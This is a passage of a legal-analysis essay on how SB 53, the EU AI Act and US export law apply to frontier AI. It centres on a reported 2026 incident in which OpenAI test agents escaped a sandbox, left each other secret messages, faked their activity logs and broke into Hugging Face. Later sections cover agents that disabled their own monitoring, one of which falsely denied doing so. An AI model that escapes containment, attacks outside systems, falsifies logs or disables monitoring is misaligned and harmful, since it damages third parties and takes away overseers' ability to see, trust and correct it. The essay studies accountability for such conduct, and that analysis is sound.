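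The legal dispute was mainly about the word "export". Customers use these models over the internet, and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had published three advisory opinions that treated remote access to software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

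Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation that the 2018 Act requires and whether it had tested other models against the same standard. At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

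No judge ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. Commerce exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30, and Legion then dropped its case. The case would have been hard to win anyway, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the general statute on judicial review of agencies, the statute the Supreme Court applied in *Loper Bright*. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, an argument courts rarely accept.

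### Old laws and major questions

Legion's lawyers might have turned to the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, a federal agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject the EPA's plan, based on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act, to move electricity generation away from coal. The majority thought it telling that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact something similar.

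The doctrine is awkward for unprecedented dangers because the Court counts novelty against the agency. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), it blocked a rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take weekly tests, partly because the agency had never adopted a measure like it in half a century. But unprecedented dangers usually call for new measures, so novelty is weak evidence of what Congress meant by words it chose to be general. Defenders of the doctrine reply that elected legislators should decide how to meet a new danger. That is persuasive when Congress has time to act, but less so when an agency believes it must act within days.

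Under the doctrine, the letter to Anthropic should not count against Commerce merely because it targeted an AI model, since a law on "emerging" technologies is obviously meant to cover things that did not exist when Congress passed it. Commerce's claim of authority over remote access is more doubtful, because it contradicted the department's own published opinions and could reach most of the cloud-computing industry. But Kavanaugh observed in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security, and a judge might well have hesitated to be the first to do so in this case.

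The doctrine limits federal agencies, so it does not threaten SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which state legislatures wrote for frontier AI. It matters when federal officials try to fill the gap with laws on exports, consumer protection or emergency powers.

### Trusting experts whom no accident has tested

Judges make mistakes about science. The day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court issued an opinion on air pollution that repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) when it meant nitrogen oxides. An agency can hire technical experts, run its own tests and revise its view when a new AI model appears. It can also act faster than most courts, which would barely have scheduled a hearing in the 18 days Commerce took to impose and withdraw its controls.

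But in most fields, people trust experts partly because events have tested them, as when an engineer's earlier bridges have stood up. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting AI catastrophes, and an official who is badly wrong about them may not find out for years. Some agencies also lack expertise. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people evaluate models for the whole EU, and the open letter to European leaders complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. If a regulator mostly repeats a company's own figures, a court has little independent judgment to defer to.

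Judges can't check the forecast against accidents either, so replacing the agency's guess with a judge's would be no improvement. But a court can check how the officials reached their conclusion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this well in *Baltimore Gas*, where it stated its assumption in public and admitted what it didn't know. Commerce did it badly, because it published no criteria when it acted and never publicly answered Anthropic's claim that rival models could do the same things. A judge could test that claim by comparing the models, without knowing how likely a catastrophe was.

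A sensible emergency rule would let an agency act first on a serious, stated concern, but the order would expire within weeks unless the agency published its reasons and a court could review them. Without a rule like this, the agency may have the last word because the dispute ends before a judge hears it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share their models with the government voluntarily. It is still undecided whether the law gives him those tools, but a developer planning its next release will probably act as if it does.

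## Applying the rules to a real incident: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without any human telling them to. The breach came closer than any earlier AI incident to the conduct that the frontier AI statutes describe.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to May 12, when an agent in a training run used shared software to leave a note for other agents. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Over the following weeks, they turned the software into a message board and found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not realise how much it mattered. Staff rebuilt the software, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests,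 but the agents had set up a new board by July 8.

The tests measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck went looking for answers on other companies' systems. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The California Attorney General says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

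The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and announced it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

### The three categories that need harm

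Two of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control in the everyday sense, but nobody appears to have been hurt.

The category for "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is harder to apply. Arnold and Llerena read it narrowly, as requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, and the breach came nowhere near either figure. On the wide reading, which seemed slightly better for a chemical attack that kills twelve people, the risk materialises when the feared kind of attack takes place, whatever its scale. The Act's list of feared conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and Hugging Face did suffer some harm.

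The wide reading is much weaker here than in the chemical case. Before passing the Act, the legislature removed financial and property damage from the loss-of-control category. If every unsupervised break-in counted as a catastrophic risk coming true, the same damage would become reportable again under a different heading. Even the wide reading requires a material risk of catastrophe to begin with, which is obvious when someone makes a chemical weapon but much less so when software agents are searching for test answers.

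### The deception category

The last category doesn't require an injury. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena examined these elements in July and found each one uncertain.

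They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but might equally have used every available means to solve a task. At the time, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On August 26, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

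The faked logs are better evidence of deception than the escape itself. An agent can escape a control without deceiving anybody, but people read logs to find out what happened, so a false log misleads them. There is still some doubt about what the agents were trying to achieve. If an agent falsified a log only to make a copied answer look like its own work, its target was the test's grading, and OpenAI could argue that grading is not "monitoring". That distinction seems too fine, since a developer grades tests to learn what its models can do.

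The law's exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get round its controls. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills on a set task in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. OpenAI could answer that anyone who removes a model's safeguards and asks it to hack has invited some rule-breaking. But asking a model to hack a test target doesn't invite it to attack a company outside the test. The agents also began exchanging messages during training runs, which were not evaluations.

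Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most capability improvements. The breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, so they consider it far from the mass harm the statute describes.

The best argument on the other side is that this element concerns risk, and a mild outcome is only weak evidence about risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer had put the yearly chance of its agents escaping into an outside system at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that such an escape would cause a billion dollars of damage at 1 in 200. The combined risk is 1 in 200,000. After a mild escape, the developer might raise the first figure to 1 in 2 and, because little damage followed, lower the second to 1 in 1,000. The combined risk would then be 1 in 2,000, a hundred times the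 earlier figure.

The escape can count as demonstrating an increased risk even if, as a developer could object, it only revealed a risk that was already there. "Demonstrates" is a natural word for revealing something, and the most sensible baseline for "increased" is the developer's previous assessment. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

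OpenAI has a better reply based on the grammar. The model must use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, so the deception itself has to show it. If the agents would have broken into Hugging Face just as easily with honest logs, the faked logs may not show much added risk. A court would need the full logs to decide, and could reasonably go either way. Still, the state's case on the deception and evaluation elements looks considerably stronger than it did in July.

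### What the state said

At an August 10 hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the Act was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The later statement is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell short. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings. Under the *Yamaha* test, a California court would give little weight to a brief remark at a hearing and much more to written guidance that took the faked logs into account.

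OpenAI could still cite the remark in a fair-notice defence if the Attorney General ever sought a penalty for not filing a report. That defence would be weaker if the 15-day reporting period began on July 20, when OpenAI connected the breach to its tests, because the period would then have ended on August 4, before Snow spoke.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law has a related weakness, since the state may never see the facts it would need to challenge a developer's decision not to file a report. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or increased danger, but the duty to report depends on already knowing the answer.

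### A "serious incident" in Europe

The EU AI Act doesn't ask about deception. DLA Piper (2025) sets out its definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
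- serious harm to property or the environment.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, and a platform for sharing AI models probably does not count as critical infrastructure. Hugging Face contained the attack, so the disruption was not irreversible.

The fundamental-rights category is more promising, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right and requires companies to keep personal data secure. The agents obtained private data, but someone would have to show that it included personal data, not just business data, and that a company had breached its obligations. The breach might also count as serious harm to property if that category covers the cost of repairing compromised servers, which the Act doesn't specify.

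The EU's code of practice is clearer. It treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, as a separate kind of reportable event, and a company must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on July 20, the deadline was July 25. The Commission has endorsed the code, and OpenAI signed it in 2025, so the company would find it awkward to argue that an attack by 700 of its agents fell outside the code. A company that had not signed could argue that a voluntary code can't add a category to the Act's definition.

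*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach.

OpenAI also reported a less harmful event. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and in September the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the takeover met the Act's definition of a serious incident. He notes that under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case. OpenAI's decision to file is therefore poor evidence that the law required it.

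Hennis also found that near misses appear three times in the code and nowhere in the Act. Companies that sign the code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and some near misses can require them to reassess their safety framework. A European provider may therefore have to do more work after a near miss even when it doesn't have to file a report.

The Commission has so far only asked questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that its requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that the Commission has asked whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

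If the Commission fined OpenAI for poor containment in July, OpenAI could object that the Commission had no power to impose fines until August 2. OpenAI might also rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing, though that argument is weaker for its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, some of whose agents copied private Hugging Face data into a public dataset. Neither objection would help a company that gave misleading answers to the Commission's questions this autumn.

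### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

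| Element of the deception category | July breach | Agent that made the false denial |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Faked logs and secret messages | A false statement about its own conduct |
| To subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable, since the agents mainly wanted test answers | It weakened monitoring directly, but the denial came afterwards |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Probably | Yes, during ordinary internal work |
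| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable, after a real attack on another company | Arguable, with no known attack |

The agent that made the false denial fits the category better on most points. OpenAI's strongest objection is that the agent had already weakened the monitoring when it made the denial. A court could answer that a cover-up keeps monitoring weak for longer, just as a guard who lies about a broken alarm prevents anyone from repairing it. The other agent probably falls outside the category, because openly disabling a monitor in the mistaken belief that it's allowed isn't deceptive.

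On risk, the state could quote the warning in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about models that can evade monitoring and act alone for long periods. OpenAI would reply that an agent that misread an instruction during routine work is far from causing mass deaths. The seriousness of the case would depend on details such as how long the monitoring was off and what other safeguards remained.

Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported this case to the state.

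### California sues without leading on its AI law

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

SB 53 may still matter to the case, although the complaint's caption cites unfair competition and nuisance law instead. The unfair competition law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the state can often prove that a practice is "unlawful" by showing that it broke another statute. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies", which would matter under SB 53 if those policies were part of the company's frontier AI framework.

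Bonta had good reasons to rely mainly on older laws. If he had sued over a missing incident report, OpenAI could have quoted a state official who said it didn't owe one. SB 53 also has no general duty to keep test environments secure, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

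Under California's Civil Code, a public nuisance harms a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. A court can order the defendant to stop it, which is useful when the danger may get worse. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

The nuisance claim has a precedent in a 2017 ruling, in which a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint had been poisoning children for decades, while most of the harm Bonta fears from OpenAI's tests hasn't happened. He will have to persuade the court that the continuing danger is already substantial and unreasonable.

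The deception claim needs less speculation because a court does not have to predict a catastrophe. OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and a court can compare those statements with the company's records from May to July.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, and tested them with safeguards removed in an environment they could exploit. He adds that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.

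The missed signs are his best evidence. A general warning about cyberattacks shows only that OpenAI foresaw the type of harm. The internal team's observation in late May is closer to a warning of a specific fault, like a mechanic's note that the brakes are failing. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, but a company is usually still responsible when one team fails to pass a warning to another.

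The complaint also states that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents support foreseeability only to the extent that they, or OpenAI's knowledge of them, came before the attack. They are also weak statistical evidence that losing control of agents is fairly safe, which OpenAI might argue in its defence if none of the 80 led to a catastrophe. Even if each incident had an independent 1 in 27 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 80 incidents.

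OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That could help OpenAI on foreseeability if nobody in the industry knew how to prevent such escapes. But if other labs knew of the problem too, the escape was not much of a surprise, and under *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice doesn't excuse a missing precaution. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

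No ruling or formal answer from OpenAI appears to have followed by early December.

### What a near miss can change

In Bray's account, a law's mischief is the problem that prompted it, so the mischief comes before the law. The Hugging Face breach can't be the mischief behind SB 53, because Governor Newsom signed the Act more than nine months before the breach. A judge who interpreted SB 53 as a response to the breach would be enforcing a law that legislators might have written afterward, in August 2026, instead of the one they passed.

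The breach can still affect how the Act applies, because some of the Act's terms depend on what people know. A developer assessing its risks in 2025 could have called a mass escape of cooperating agents a theoretical possibility, but a developer doing so in 2027 will have to explain why it won't happen again. Ziosi and colleagues write that earlier hypothetical risks, such as unauthorised access to outside databases, have become "serious, documented concerns". A European court applying *Pfizer* could no longer dismiss an autonomous break-in as conjecture.

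The same reasoning doesn't work for a phrase like "bodily injury". Its meaning doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about AI, so a stolen password wouldn't count as an injury no matter how many near misses there had been.

"Loss of control" is somewhere in between. The Act doesn't define it, and before 2026 a lawyer could have argued that a model is out of control only if it copies itself somewhere its developer can't reach. The Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's own computers for most of the incident, yet Bonta, reporters and researchers all described the events as a loss of control. A judge may fairly use those descriptions as evidence of how people understand the phrase. That evidence would help the state in a later case involving an injury, but it can't make the July breach reportable.

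Judges should be more careful with the argument that calls to amend SB 53 prove it doesn't cover the breach. People often ask for an amendment because the law is unclear, or because they don't want to wait for a court to decide. If California amends SB 53, its courts will usually presume that a material change in wording changes the law, but they also accept that some amendments only clarify it. The legislature could avoid a dispute over whether the amendment changed the law or clarified it by stating which it intends.

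### Proposals to amend SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked that SB 53, the California law it had lobbied against a year earlier, "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

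*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI made much the same argument against state rules in 2025, when it told Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb the costs that large firms can. California could meet much of Kimura's concern by applying the new duties only to companies above SB 53's existing $500 million revenue threshold.

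Even with better monitoring, the state might not learn of a break-in, because a company could detect one, apply the current definition of a critical safety incident and again decide that it owed no report. Arnold and Llerena want to require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced dangerous capabilities or failures of safety and security. They would also give an agency narrow power to refine these categories and let companies report less urgent events periodically.

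Their approach would cover more of this year's incidents. A rule limited to break-ins and confidential data would cover the Hugging Face breach but might miss the agents that disabled their own monitoring, which was a clear safety failure. Their approach would not necessarily overwhelm the state with reports. Even if OpenAI had reported each of its 80 or so losses of control, an official could have read every report, and most could have gone into a periodic summary.

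Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that the work wasn't finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. He is probably right. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or when important controls failed, and neither category required deception or injury. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection that makes SB 53's last element uncertain.

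Newsom's office replied to criticism of the veto by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". So far the legislature has held the August hearing but does not appear to have passed an amendment. OpenAI made its proposal only ten days before the session's deadline for passing most bills. The new legislature convenes on December 7, 2026. If it amends the reporting rules because of the Hugging Face breach, judges will be able to interpret the new wording in light of a mischief that actually occurred.
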